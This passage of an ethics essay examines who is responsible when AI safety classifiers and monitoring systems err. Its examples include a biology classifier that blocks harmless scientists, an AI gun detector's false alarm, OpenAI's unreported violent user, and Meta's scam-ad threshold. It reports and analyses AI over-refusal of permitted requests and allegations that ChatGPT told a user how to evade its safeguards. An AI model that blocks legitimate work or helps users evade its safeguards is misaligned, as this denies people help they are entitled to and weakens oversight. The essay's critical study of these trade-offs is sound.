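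The margin usually works like the cordon. Suppose that openly harmful requests score at least 0.8, and that an attacker can lower the score by up to 0.3 by disguising a request. A threshold of 0.8 would miss many disguised attacks, so the company sets it at 0.5, which catches them but also blocks every harmless request that scores between 0.5 and 0.8. The company refuses the shop owner's request, which scores 0.6, because that score doesn't rule out a disguised attack. At the moment of decision, protecting against other requests is therefore the same as responding to the small risk that this one is an attack. The plan would have worked perfectly if the classifier had stopped every disguised attack and let every harmless request through.

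The two reasons can be told apart when the company knows more about a request than its score. Suppose an employee checks the shop owner's request and confirms that it is innocent. If the company still refuses him, it can no longer justify the refusal by the risk that his own request is harmful. It might fear that an exception would show attackers where the threshold lies or give them wording to copy. Refusing him is then part of keeping the rule free of exceptions, and his case is closer to the orchard owner's.

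Some low-risk dual-use requests are nearly harmless. They include requests to find vulnerabilities that other models or tools can already find, where a truthful answer would give an attacker almost nothing new. The company says it is not highly concerned about the low-risk category, yet it blocks a large fraction of it to reduce the number of high-risk requests that get through. The case for blocking the nearly harmless requests rests almost entirely on the classifier's inability to tell them from more dangerous ones. They are still part of a safety margin, but the justification for blocking them weakens as the classifier improves. A company that kept the margin just as wide after its classifier could tell them apart would have to be blocking them for some other purpose.

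### Keeping biologists waiting

Another reason the company gave for blocking almost all of biology was that this let it release Fable 5 to people in other fields while it continued to work on the classifier. Otherwise, it says, it would have had to delay general access by weeks or months. The launch post had said that the priority was a safe release as soon as possible, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 likewise says that the company put coverage ahead of precision to launch sooner.

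On this account, the broad block was a means to an early release. But the release was possible because the block kept dangerous help from attackers, and it could have gone ahead on the same day even if honest biologists had received their answers. The company had no tool that could separate the two groups well enough, so it knowingly chose one that blocked both. The question of how far it intended the biologists' loss is another instance of the closeness problem.

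Warren Quinn's 1989 paper on direct agency compares two cases. In the first, doctors who lack the resources to treat everyone with a new disease treat the patients who are easiest to cure and leave the harder ones untreated. In the second, doctors leave the harder patients untreated to learn how the disease progresses. The same patients go without treatment, but Quinn thought the second choice harder to justify because the doctors benefit from the patients' illness. Fable 5's launch looks like the first case, since the company served the users it could serve safely and left the difficult ones for later.

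The case would look more like the second if Anthropic had needed to block biologists to improve the classifier. The company keeps traffic for 30 days, partly to identify false positives, but it didn't need to refuse anyone to do this. A developer can run a classifier on real requests and study its mistakes without blocking any of them, as Anthropic's researchers have done with another system.

The biologists' complaint also depends on what the company would otherwise have done. A doctor who wanted help with lab results waited 59 days from the launch to the announcement of the August update. If Anthropic had held Fable 5 back until the narrower classifier was ready, she would have waited about as long, and so would everybody else, so the early release did her little harm by comparison. She has a better complaint if the company could have built the narrower classifier sooner. In the month before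 the launch, it doubled the number of people working on the model's safeguards by moving staff from other teams, so it had some control over how much effort went into them.

This defence is much weaker in the virologist's case. Even a classifier that understood her question perfectly would block it, because the company doesn't yet have a way to check who she is.

### What do 0.38% and 0.05% measure?

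Before Fable 5, Anthropic had published refusal figures for two generations of a system that guards against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic calls the system Constitutional Classifiers because its training is guided by a constitution, a written list of permitted and forbidden content. For example, the constitution permits recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

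Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, found that their classifiers raised the refusal rate on Claude.ai traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) adds that the difference was not statistically significant. In automated tests, the model refused over 95% of attempts to get round its safeguards with the classifiers, compared with 14% without them. An earlier prototype also resisted attack, but it refused too many harmless queries to be practical.

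The second figure, 0.05%, is the total share of queries flagged by a newer system that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They ran it in the background on real traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. They compare this figure with the earlier 0.38%, which suggests that refusals fell to less than a seventh of what they were. Their own results for the older design suggest a smaller drop.

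| Source | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | 0.38 percentage points | Increase in refusals after adding classifiers |
| Cunningham and colleagues, older design | 0.073% | Share of all queries refused |
| Cunningham and colleagues, newer system | 0.05% | Share of all queries refused |

Measured the same way, refusals fell by about a third. Two intermediate versions refused even less often, at rates of 0.038% and 0.036%, but they cost more to run and testers found ways to bypass them somewhat more often.

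None of these figures is a false-positive rate, because refusals include genuine attacks. The newer system wrongly refused at most about 500 queries in a million, which would be the number if every query it flagged had been harmless. We also can't compare 0.05% of queries directly with Fable 5's "less than 5% of sessions", because a session may contain many queries and Fable 5's classifiers have a much broader scope.

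For their tests, Cunningham and colleagues adjusted each classifier to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations. Like the ceilings discussed earlier, this setting doesn't show that they wanted the refusals. But a team that looked only at the 0.1% could miss differences in whose harmless requests were refused. Although all the classifiers had the same overall setting, one of the lower-compute classifiers, which reads the model's internal activity, flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the others did.

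### Refusals trained into the model

A developer can also train the model itself to decline requests. No engineer then chooses a numerical threshold. Training makes the model more or less likely to answer, and the developer tests it to learn roughly which requests it will decline.

In Claude's constitution, which describes how Anthropic wants the model to behave, Anthropic treats such refusals as policies. It asks Claude to imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and to choose the response that would be best across all of them. Claude should refuse some tasks even if only one in a thousand, or one in a million, of those users would use the answer to hurt people. It should help with other tasks even if most of the senders mean badly, because they could do little damage or because the remaining users would benefit greatly.

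If one in a thousand people who send a request would misuse the answer, refusing all of them is the better policy only if that misuse is more than 999 times as bad as a single wrongful refusal. If one in a million would misuse it, the misuse must be more than 999,999 times as bad.

A developer who adopts a policy based on this reasoning expects to turn away 999 innocent people for each dangerous one, so these refusals aren't caused by a mistake about the sender. They are much more like margin blocks or dual-use exclusions than scoring errors. Trained models also make ordinary mistakes, such as refusing to explain how to "kill" a frozen computer program.

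Unlike a filter, a conversational model can ask a beekeeper who asks about acid vapour what she wants it for. She might lie, but her reply narrows the group the model has to consider from everyone who would ask about acid vapour to those who would also describe mites, hive sizes and the time of year. That narrower group probably contains a smaller share of attackers, so the best policy may be to help. A developer who trains a model to refuse before asking gives up this chance to avoid refusing innocent users.

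OpenAI introduced a different approach, called safe completions, with GPT-5 in 2025. It trains the model to give the most helpful answer that stays within safety limits, rather than mainly to judge whether a user means harm. The beekeeper might receive a general explanation and advice to follow the product label, but not detailed instructions for producing the vapour. She loses less than she would from a flat refusal, but OpenAI intends to withhold those details from everyone, so her loss is a small dual-use exclusion. The company also uses separate classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues describe a system in which a filter that uses little compute first picks out sensitive topics such as biology, and a check that uses more compute follows.

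Researchers measure excessive caution by giving models harmless requests that look alarming and counting the refusals. On OR-Bench, a collection of 80,000 such prompts presented in 2025, models that refuse more toxic requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. This is the trade-off between misses and false positives, even though nobody set a visible threshold.

Tests of over-refusal can miss most of what users experience. The system card for Fable 5 reports very low rates of over-refusal in the areas tested, yet the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. For the next version, the company ran its standard safety evaluations on Mythos 5.1, which has more permissive safeguards, and found that the model rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics. A classifier can still block a request that the model would answer, so evaluators have to test the model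 and its classifiers together to find out how often a product refuses or blocks harmless requests.

### Does a refusal harm anyone?

A company might accept that it intends some refusals but deny that it intends any harm. On this view, a refused user has only failed to receive a benefit. Anthropic had no duty to build Fable 5, and a shop that decides not to sell fireworks doesn't injure the customers who wanted them.

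On the usual account, an event harms people if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. How much a refusal harms someone therefore depends on what "otherwise" means. If the filter had let the beekeeper's question through, she would have treated her hive on time, so the refusal delayed the treatment by a week. If the chatbot had never existed, she would have gone straight to the manual, so she lost only the time she spent asking. The beekeeper will prefer the first comparison and the company the second.

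The company's comparison is reasonable for a new user with no particular claim to an answer, but less convincing for people who have paid or made plans. Suppose a programmer began a project with Fable 5 in June, and in July the new classifier started interrupting her debugging. If the model had never existed, she would have chosen another tool and might be finished by now, so she is worse off even by the company's comparison. The student who unknowingly received a weakened answer is also worse off, because without Fable 5 she would have looked for a better one.

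Users also pay for some refusals. According to the current help page, when the biology classifier blocks a request before Fable produces any output, the company still charges for it, to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards. At the base price of $10 per million input tokens (word fragments), a refused question about a 200,000-token document would cost about $2. Charging an innocent user doesn't deter attackers, so the company only foresees that loss. It also limits these charges to the categories with its lowest false-positive rates, which suggests that it is trying to avoid charging innocent people. But the user has still paid for something she did not receive, and it would be strange to call that loss a withheld benefit.

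These differences matter in the virologist's case, where the company clearly intended the refusal. If she loses only a somewhat better answer than Opus 5 can give, the company has deliberately withheld a benefit, and a restriction on intended harm hardly applies. She might still object that the company was unfair to offer the benefit to others but not to her. If her laboratory already depended on Fable 5 for work that no other model can do, withdrawing it would set her back. On McMahan's definition, that would be direct harmful agency if the company intended to withdraw the help and believed this would significantly harm her.

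How much a block harms a user also depends on what happens next. In Claude's apps, another model normally answers within the same conversation. A user who has turned off automatic switching must edit the message or send it to another model herself, and customers of products built on Fable get a fallback only if the developer has set one up. A nurse with an urgent question about an antidote could lose a few seconds in one product and get no answer in another, even though the same classifier blocked her question at the same threshold in both.

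## Who is responsible for false alarms and missed alarms in monitoring systems?

When a filter blocks the beekeeper's question, she loses the answer at once, but a monitoring alarm does not affect her until someone responds to it. If the system flags her conversation as a possible poisoning plot, an employee may close the alert after ten seconds, or armed police may come to her door. A correct alarm protects nobody unless someone reads it, believes it and acts in time.

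### From score to action

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles conversations about violence. Classifiers and other automated tools flag a conversation or account. Trained reviewers then read it in context and dismiss it, ban the user or escalate the case. Investigators assess the most worrying cases against structured criteria, and the company notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to others. People set a threshold at every step, either as a number or as a written standard such as imminent and credible risk.

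The later steps need staff, who can handle only a limited number of alerts. Suppose thresholds A and B now trigger alarms instead of blocks, and the staff have time to read 2,000 alerts properly. Suppose also that they recognise every dangerous message they read.

| | Threshold A | Threshold B |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | about 10,090 | about 1,070 |
| Dangerous messages among them | 90 | 70 |
| Found if staff pick alerts at random | about 18 | 70 |
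| Found if staff read the highest scores first | about 72 | 70 |

The lower threshold produces 20 more correct alerts, but if the staff pick which alerts to read at random, they find 52 fewer dangerous messages because they spend more of their time on false positives. Reading the highest-scoring alerts first avoids this, but then the staff never reach most of the alerts that score between A and B. In practice, the threshold is then close to B, whatever the designer chose.

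The staff might instead skim all the alerts. In the 33 hours or so it takes to read 2,000 alerts at a minute each, they could spend only 12 seconds on each of the 10,090 alerts at threshold A. If they recognise fewer than 78% of the dangerous messages at that speed, they will again find fewer than at B. They may also stop expecting to find anything, because 99% of the alerts at A are false. When repeated false alarms lead people to ignore real ones, it is called alert fatigue.

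Rarity alone makes people worse at searching. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Correct alerts are about as rare at threshold A, where they make up 0.9% of all alerts.

In *Operationalizing Fairness*, Singh, Kalita and Singh (2026) accounted for limited capacity to intervene when choosing a threshold. Their method finds the threshold that best balances misses, false positives and differences between groups, then the lowest threshold that keeps the number of interventions within capacity, and uses the higher of the two. They tested it on data about income, reoffending and diabetes. When capacity was 25% of cases, it determined the threshold in 80.8% of 9,000 configurations. Raising capacity from 10% to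 30% increased the share of high-risk cases caught from about 26% to 53%.

The 80.8% depends heavily on how the researchers weighted the errors. Without a limit, the preferred thresholds in their main comparison would have flagged about 99% of people, so a 25% limit was bound to matter. They also did not study alarms or tired reviewers. But when capacity determines the threshold, as it does under their rule, the manager who decides how many reviewers to hire is also deciding how many dangerous cases to miss, and discussions of thresholds tend to leave that manager out.

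### A snack bag in Baltimore County

On 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, a student at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, was outside the school with friends after football practice. He had finished a bag of Doritos and put the bag in his pocket. The district's AI weapon detector, Omnilert, which searches images from about 9,500 school cameras, flagged him as possibly carrying a gun. The Baltimore Banner published the school officials' timeline:

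- **7:04 p.m.** The detector warned staff of a possible gun.
- **7:05–7:06 p.m.** Safety staff checked the image and cancelled the alert.
- **7:17 p.m.** The principal, who had not seen the cancellation, reported the alert to the school's resource officer, who called the local police precinct.
- **7:23 p.m.** Police arrived, having received a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

Allen told The Baltimore Banner that officers pointed guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him. They found only the bag. Maryland's inspector general for education later reported that the principal had opened the alert from a text message, watched the video and enlarged the image, and noticed the cancellation only after police had cleared the grounds. Fifteen people had received the alert, ten of them from the police department. The inspector general recommended that the district review how many people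 receive alerts, and that staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages.

Omnilert admitted that the alert was a false positive but said the system had "functioned as intended", because its role is to pass cases quickly to people for review. *Handcuffed for Eating Doritos* (2025), an opinion essay in Education Week, objected that if success means pointing guns at a child with a snack, we must question these systems. The company's claim is defensible for the detector but not for the whole process. The detector's makers built it to pass on anything that might be a gun and had no use for an alarm about a snack bag, so by the failure test they foresaw such alarms but did not intend them. In the wider process, police came even though the alert had been cancelled, which was supposed to mean that nobody took any action.

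The district had received thousands of earlier alerts since buying the system in 2023, and fewer than 1% required a call to law enforcement. Some of the rest may have been correct, since a camera can detect a real gun carried by a police officer.

Software that scans pupils' school accounts for signs of violence or self-harm also produces many false alarms. In 2025, the Associated Press obtained records from Lawrence, Kansas, where a program called Gaggle had alerted the school district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them non-issues, including over 200 from homework. That precision is far better than threshold A's, but an alarm about a pupil's private writing can lead to an interview with the head teacher, or worse. Even a fairly precise system can therefore do a lot of harm.

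### Does the responder's choice relieve the designer?

Omnilert's defenders can say that an alert is not an order to draw guns. The officers could have approached Allen differently, and their training is meant to help them decide how. The process also included a human check, which found the error within two minutes. If the principal had dealt directly with the central security staff, as the district expected, Allen would have gone home without meeting the police. People who build a reasonable safeguard into a plan are usually entitled to rely on others to use it, as a drug company relies on pharmacists to check prescriptions.

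However, the officers were acting on what the alarm had led others to tell them. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued in *Causation in the Law* (1959) that we normally stop tracing a harm back to earlier people when someone later makes a free, deliberate and informed choice to cause it. The officers' choice was not informed in this sense, because they had a false report of a person with a weapon. Armed police can be expected to treat someone reported to have a weapon as dangerous. If an officer had beaten Allen after finding the bag, the wrong would have been much more clearly his own, because he would have known the report was false.

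The designer can also foresee that reviewers will make mistakes. Suppose a detector raises 1,000 false alarms a year and reviewers stop 99% of them. The other ten still reach the police, and a designer who knows both figures foresees ten frightening searches. Adding reviewers makes the threshold easier to justify because it reduces the harm, but the designer still foresees the harm that remains.

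Someone also has to decide how alerts are reviewed. If the principal had received only alerts that safety staff had confirmed, the cancellation would have protected Allen. In a real shooting, though, the principal would have learned of the gun a minute or two later, and more people could have died. Whoever chose to alert everyone at once accepted more false alarms to get faster warnings, and should be able to defend that choice.

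The principal and the officers may still be to blame, because responsibility is not a fixed amount that people divide between them. If two guards each fail to check the same door, one guard's failure does not reduce the other's fault.

### The account OpenAI did not report

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged a ChatGPT account belonging to Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, over conversations about gun violence. The company banned the account but did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself.

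The miss occurred after the classifier had flagged this account, when people decided not to report it. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O’Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice-president, wrote that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral. She said it had since made the criteria more flexible, because a user who poses an imminent risk may never mention a target, a means or a time. Under the new criteria, it would report the account. In April, OpenAI still described its standard as an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". It had therefore lowered the threshold mainly by changing what evidence could meet it.

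Van Rootselaar also got around the ban by opening a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after her name became public.

Seven families sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in April, and 30 more people who were present at the shooting sued in September. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators recommended alerting the police and that the company's public relations side overruled them (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). OpenAI denies that public relations played any part. British Columbia has also sued. On 3 December, a federal judge ordered the release of most of the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT (The Canadian Press, 2026, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*). OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the cases, and the hearing is scheduled for 11 February 2027 (EconoTimes,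 2026, *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*). No court has ruled on OpenAI's liability.

If the investigators recommended a report, OpenAI can't defend the decision not to call the police merely as the unlucky result of a general threshold. Somebody would have considered her individual case, heard that she was dangerous and decided against calling.

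If the allegation is false, we have to ask whether the threshold was reasonable. Suppose a company bans 1,000 accounts a year for conversations like these, and one of the owners will go on to kill. Reporting all of them would send police to 999 people who would never kill anyone, and some of those visits might go as badly as the one at Kenwood. If the police could always prevent the killing, reporting everyone would be worthwhile only if the killing was more than 999 times as bad as a needless visit. If they could prevent it half the time, it would have to be about 2,000 times as bad. Many people would accept either ratio for an attack that killed eight, but the answer depends on how gently the police treat the other 999.

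Reporting also affects privacy. Al-Sibai described users as incensed when OpenAI disclosed in 2025 that it might refer threatening conversations to the police. After the shooting, critics complained that the company had reported too little. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, said such companies "cannot be trusted to set their own reporting thresholds", according to Island Social Trends (2026). *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, by the law professor Michael Geist (2026), put more emphasis on making companies disclose how they handle such cases than on having them report more users.

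Lowering a reporting threshold also creates a duty to review cases that were not reported under the old one. After OpenAI loosened its criteria, its files could include accounts that it had decided not to report but would report under the new rules. According to The Logic, Canada's AI minister asked the company to reassess the previous year's flagged messages, and said Altman had told him this was already under way. The company already knows of the people in those files, so it can look for the dangerous ones without waiting for a new alert.

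### Doing harm and allowing it

Many philosophers think it is harder to justify doing harm than allowing it. Someone who pushes a stranger into a river does harm, while someone who walks past a drowning stranger allows it. False alarms usually do harm, and missed alarms usually allow it. On this view, OpenAI's failure to call the police allowed the deaths in Tumbler Ridge, because the people there would have been in the same danger from Van Rootselaar if the company had never monitored her conversations. Allen, by contrast, was in no danger until a false alarm brought armed police to him.

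A designer who accepts this difference should give false alarms extra weight. Suppose she thinks a miss causes 450 times as much suffering as a false alarm. If she counts doing harm as twice as bad as allowing it, a miss is then only 225 times as bad as a false alarm, and her threshold rises from about 0.22% to 0.44%.

One could object that the designer makes a single choice that produces both kinds of error, so it is artificial to call one doing harm and the other allowing it. Moving from threshold A to B also seems to take protection away from people who had it. Jeff McMahan's *Killing, Letting Die, and Withdrawing Aid* (1993) helps with such cases. An enemy who pulls a safety net from under a falling person kills that person. A firefighter who is holding the net and moves it to catch two other people lets the first person die. Similarly, a hacker who disables a monitor does harm, while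 a company that raises its own threshold withdraws help it was providing. The company's defence is weaker if others have come to depend on that help, as when a school dismisses its guards because it has bought a weapon detector.

Merely allowing harm does not excuse someone who could easily have prevented it. We would condemn a person who watched a child drown to keep his shoes dry, and a company can call the police with very little effort. The best defence of a high reporting threshold is therefore the harm that reports do to innocent users, not the claim that the company would merely be allowing deaths.

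OpenAI may also have done more than allow harm. The plaintiffs accuse it of aiding and abetting the shooting, and the magazine Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had told Van Rootselaar how to get around its safeguards. OpenAI says that the plaintiffs quote the conversations selectively, and that ChatGPT refused over 1,800 times and urged her to seek professional help in more than 500 replies. If ChatGPT did help her prepare, OpenAI supplied part of the means of attack, and the argument about allowing harm applies only to its failure to report her.

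### Another person's crime

Hart and Honoré's principle seems to be a better defense for OpenAI than for Omnilert, because Van Rootselaar knew what she was doing, while the officers at Kenwood had false information. One could question how free her choice was, since, according to the judge's order, she had told ChatGPT that she was a minor with mental health problems. But she still chose to carry out the attack, and nobody at OpenAI wanted it.

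The principle is weakest when someone's job is to prevent that kind of choice. A night watchman who lets a burglar in can't excuse himself by saying the burglar decided to steal. A monitor for violent plans exists only because some users may decide to carry them out, so those users' decisions can't by themselves excuse the monitor's failures.

It is harder to say whether OpenAI had taken on a watchman's task. As Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports, the company argues that it lacks the special duty of a psychotherapist whose patient seriously threatens a readily identifiable person. A therapist usually knows the patient, while OpenAI has never met the hundreds of millions of people it serves. But by June 2025 its employees were already reading flagged conversations to decide whether to call the police. OpenAI had therefore taken on at least part of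 the task, which the people at risk could not do themselves because they couldn't see the conversations.

This argument gives companies a reason not to monitor users. A company that reads a dangerous user's messages learns about that user, while a competitor that doesn't monitor knows only that some of its users are probably dangerous. If we blamed only the first company for missing dangerous users, the easiest way to avoid blame would be to stop monitoring. The second company therefore has to justify its decision not to monitor, including to people whom monitoring would have saved.

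## When do a platform's moderation errors serve its own purposes?

Some companies gain from their mistakes. A social network that fails to catch a fraudulent advertiser keeps getting the advertiser's money. It also avoids the risk of a lawsuit when it removes a lawful post that looked illegal. The designer of the chemical weapons filter, by contrast, gains nothing when the filter refuses the beekeeper.

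A company can profit from the harm its errors cause without intending that harm, just as an undertaker earns money from deaths without intending them. But the profit gives the company a reason to leave an error uncorrected, and if it comes to rely on that profit, the error starts to look more like a means than a side effect.

### Meta's higher threshold for removing posts

In January 2025, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, openly chose to accept that its filters would miss more content that broke its rules. In *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes*, a video about the new moderation policies, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg (2025) called for the company to return to its roots in free expression. The law and economics blog Truth on the Market (2025) quotes him saying that Meta's filters would need "much higher confidence" before removing content, and that this was "a trade-off".

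Meta estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) says the company halved its mistakes in the United States by the end of March, partly by raising thresholds and partly by switching off systems that erred too often. By August, Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reported a reduction of more than 75%.

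Meta then began publishing worldwide precision figures for its removals. Its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives over 90% for Facebook and over 87% for Instagram, and its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives about 91% and 92% for the middle of 2026. In between, a bug briefly more than doubled the number of false positives, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). Meta also says that it wrongly removes less than 0.1% of everything people post, which could still mean up to 100 million wrongful removals for every 100 billion posts.

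A company can halve its wrongful removals by removing half as much content. EMARKETER's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reports that Meta removed 3.4 million posts as hateful in the first quarter of 2025, down from 7.4 million a year earlier. If the same share of those removals had been wrong in both years, the number of posts wrongly removed as hateful would have fallen by 54% without any improvement in the classifier.

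It is harder to tell how many more harmful posts Meta missed. Meta said the amount of prohibited content was largely unchanged in most categories, although Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* noted increases in violent content and bullying on Facebook. SMEX, a digital rights organisation, objected that Meta had also changed how it assesses violations such as hate speech, so the figures probably don't reflect what is happening on its platforms. If Meta no longer prohibits a post, leaving it up doesn't count as a miss, just as blocking the virologist didn't count as a false positive under Anthropic's definition.

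The misses in this case look like side effects. Meta's stated plan was to remove fewer innocent posts, and it would have worked better with a classifier that also caught all the abuse. Meta may later have come closer to such a classifier for nudity on Facebook, which fell from 0.10–0.11% of views at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. Meta credits large language models, which found violations that its older systems had missed.

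### The 95% rule for suspected scammers

Meta's treatment of fraudulent advertisers is more controversial because those advertisers pay it. In November 2025, Reuters published an investigation based on internal Meta documents, which The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces. According to the documents, Meta banned an advertiser only if its automated systems put the probability of fraud at 95% or higher. If the probability was lower but fraud was still likely, Meta charged the advertiser more. The company had projected that scams and banned goods would bring in about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion.

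Under the cost rule, a 95% threshold makes sense if banning an honest advertiser is 19 times as bad as keeping a fraudulent one. That gives suspected scammers more protection than Blackstone's ratio of ten to one gives suspected criminals. If the scores are accurate, 90 of every 100 advertisers who score 90% are fraudsters, and Meta would ban none of them.

In Meta's defence, a ban can ruin an honest small business, and the company had a milder measure for doubtful cases, which was to charge higher prices. If the higher prices stop some scams, a ban prevents less additional harm, which is a reason to set a higher threshold for it. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said that the documents gave a selective view and that the 10% estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads. He said the true number was lower but declined to give an updated figure. He added that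 user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months.

### Fraud, revenue or neither?

Meta doesn't need anyone to be cheated. If every suspected scammer turned out to be selling real handbags, Meta would collect the same fees and receive fewer complaints. Under the failure test, a harm is intended only if the plan would fail without it, so Meta foresees the victims' losses but does not intend them.

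Whether the plan depends on the scammers' money is a separate question. Suppose engineers offered Meta a free detector that would ban every fraudster and nobody else. If Meta chose the 95% threshold only to protect honest advertisers, it should switch the detector on immediately. If Meta depends on revenue from scams, it will want to delay until it can replace the money.

Some of the documents suggest that Meta depended on revenue from scam ads. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take action that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million. That is less than 4% of the $3.5 billion that, according to another document, Meta earned every six months from the scam ads with the greatest legal risk. The manager in charge pointed out that the limit also covered harmless ads blocked by mistake. But it included lost revenue from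 scammers, which a limit meant only to protect honest advertisers would have left out. Stone said that the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

The documents also describe Meta treating big spenders more leniently. Meta could block a small advertiser after eight flags for financial fraud, while some "High Value Accounts" collected more than 500 strikes and stayed open. This could be innocent, because an honest company that runs thousands of ads will attract more false alarms than one that runs ten. To check, Meta could compare the share of each advertiser's ads that it flagged. If Meta tolerated a higher share of flagged ads from big spenders whose ads were no more likely to be honest, protecting honest businesses wouldn't explain the difference.

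According to a second Reuters investigation, a special team cut scams and other banned content from 19% to 9% of Meta's advertising revenue from China in the second half of 2024. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. When an employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies behind one group of offending accounts, a colleague answered that "the revenue impact is too high". Stone said that the team was always meant to be temporary and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts against scams everywhere.

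Meta's decision not to require identity checks of all advertisers is weaker evidence. Santa Clara County's *Complaint for Violations of the False Advertising Law* (2026), a lawsuit that relies heavily on the Reuters reports, says Meta expected universal checks to reduce scams but also to cut its advertising revenue by almost 5%. Some of that loss would have come from honest businesses that couldn't or wouldn't complete the checks. Meta has since expanded verification. According to The Record's *Meta says it culled millions of scam ads*, the company wants verified advertisers to provide 90% of its advertising revenue by the end of 2026, up from 70% in March, and says the rest will come from low-risk businesses such as local ice cream shops.

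### Mixed motives

Meta may have wanted both to protect honest advertisers and to keep the money, but that doesn't make the missed scams a means to either end. Surgeons who are paid per operation may be glad of the fee, but we don't conclude that they operate for the money if they would have recommended the same treatment on a fixed salary.

We can test a threshold the same way, by asking what Meta would have chosen if it had to give all the revenue from suspected scammers to charity. If it would still have chosen 95%, the revenue was welcome but didn't affect the choice. If it would have chosen 80%, concern for honest advertisers doesn't explain why it kept the advertisers who scored between 80% and 95%. It kept them because they paid, so running their ads was a means of earning revenue.

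Even then, Meta would not strictly intend the victims' losses, but its position would be much worse than that of the weapons filter's designer, who gains nothing by involving the beekeeper. Meta sells its users' attention, which is also how the scam reaches its victims. On Warren Quinn's account of direct agency, harming people is harder to justify when the harm comes through an involvement that serves your purpose. One could reply that the scammer does the cheating and that most people scroll past the ad, but this is less persuasive in the case of people who have already clicked on a scam, because Meta's personalisation makes them likely to see more.

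Santa Clara County alleges, "on information and belief", that Meta can show more illicit ads by raising the 95% threshold, and could do so to hit revenue targets. "On information and belief" means that the county believes the claim but may not have direct proof, and being able to raise the threshold for revenue doesn't show that Meta has done so. But suppose a manager who was $50 million short of a revenue target raised the threshold to 97% to make up the difference. The manager would have to work out how many more suspected scammers to keep, so the missed scams would be part of the plan, and closer still to being a means.

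The higher prices for suspected scammers, which Meta calls "penalty bids", are harder to interpret. The county argues that Meta is taking a share of the proceeds of fraud. Meta says the aim is to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that in tests scam reports fell and total advertising revenue fell slightly. If so, the policy is like a cigarette tax, which raises money from smoking while discouraging it. A government can collect the tax and still sincerely want people to stop smoking, but we would doubt its sincerity if it closed a successful stop-smoking clinic because tax revenue had fallen.

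Meta's targets for reducing scams leave room for the same doubt. Executives planned to cut the share of revenue from scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods from 10.1% in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025. As the county points out, a growing company can reduce this share without reducing the number of scam ads. Meta's revenue in 2025 was about $201 billion, and 7.3% of that is $14.7 billion, so Meta could have met its target with only about an 8% fall in income from these ads.

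### Lawsuits over scam advertising

In December 2025, the US Virgin Islands sued Meta under the territory's consumer laws, citing the 95% rule, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Meta is sued by US Virgin Islands over ads for scams* (2025). Santa Clara County sued in May 2026, and on 22 October Rhode Island became the first state to do so, according to *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements* from the Rhode Island Attorney General's Office. Meta denies Santa Clara's allegations and says the Reuters reporting behind them distorts its motives.

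In Miami Herald's *California county sues Meta, alleging it made billions from scam ads*, the law professor Eric Goldman explains that Meta may rely on Section 230, a federal law that generally protects websites from liability for what other people post, including ads. Meta has won with this argument before. The Consumer Federation of America, which has brought its own case, replies that the law does not grant "sweeping immunity" (MediaPost's *Consumer Federation Battles Meta Over Scam Ads* (2026)). A federal judge has also dismissed, for now, two proposed class actions over nearly $30 million in investors' losses (Law360's *Meta Slips Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Scam Ads, For Now*). The judge ruled that federal securities law barred the claims, and the ruling did not depend on why Meta left the ads up.

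### Removing lawful posts to avoid liability

Platforms can also benefit from removing too much. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, a platform may become liable for an illegal post if it knows about the post and doesn't act promptly. A user whose lawful post is removed can appeal, but rarely has enough at stake to sue.

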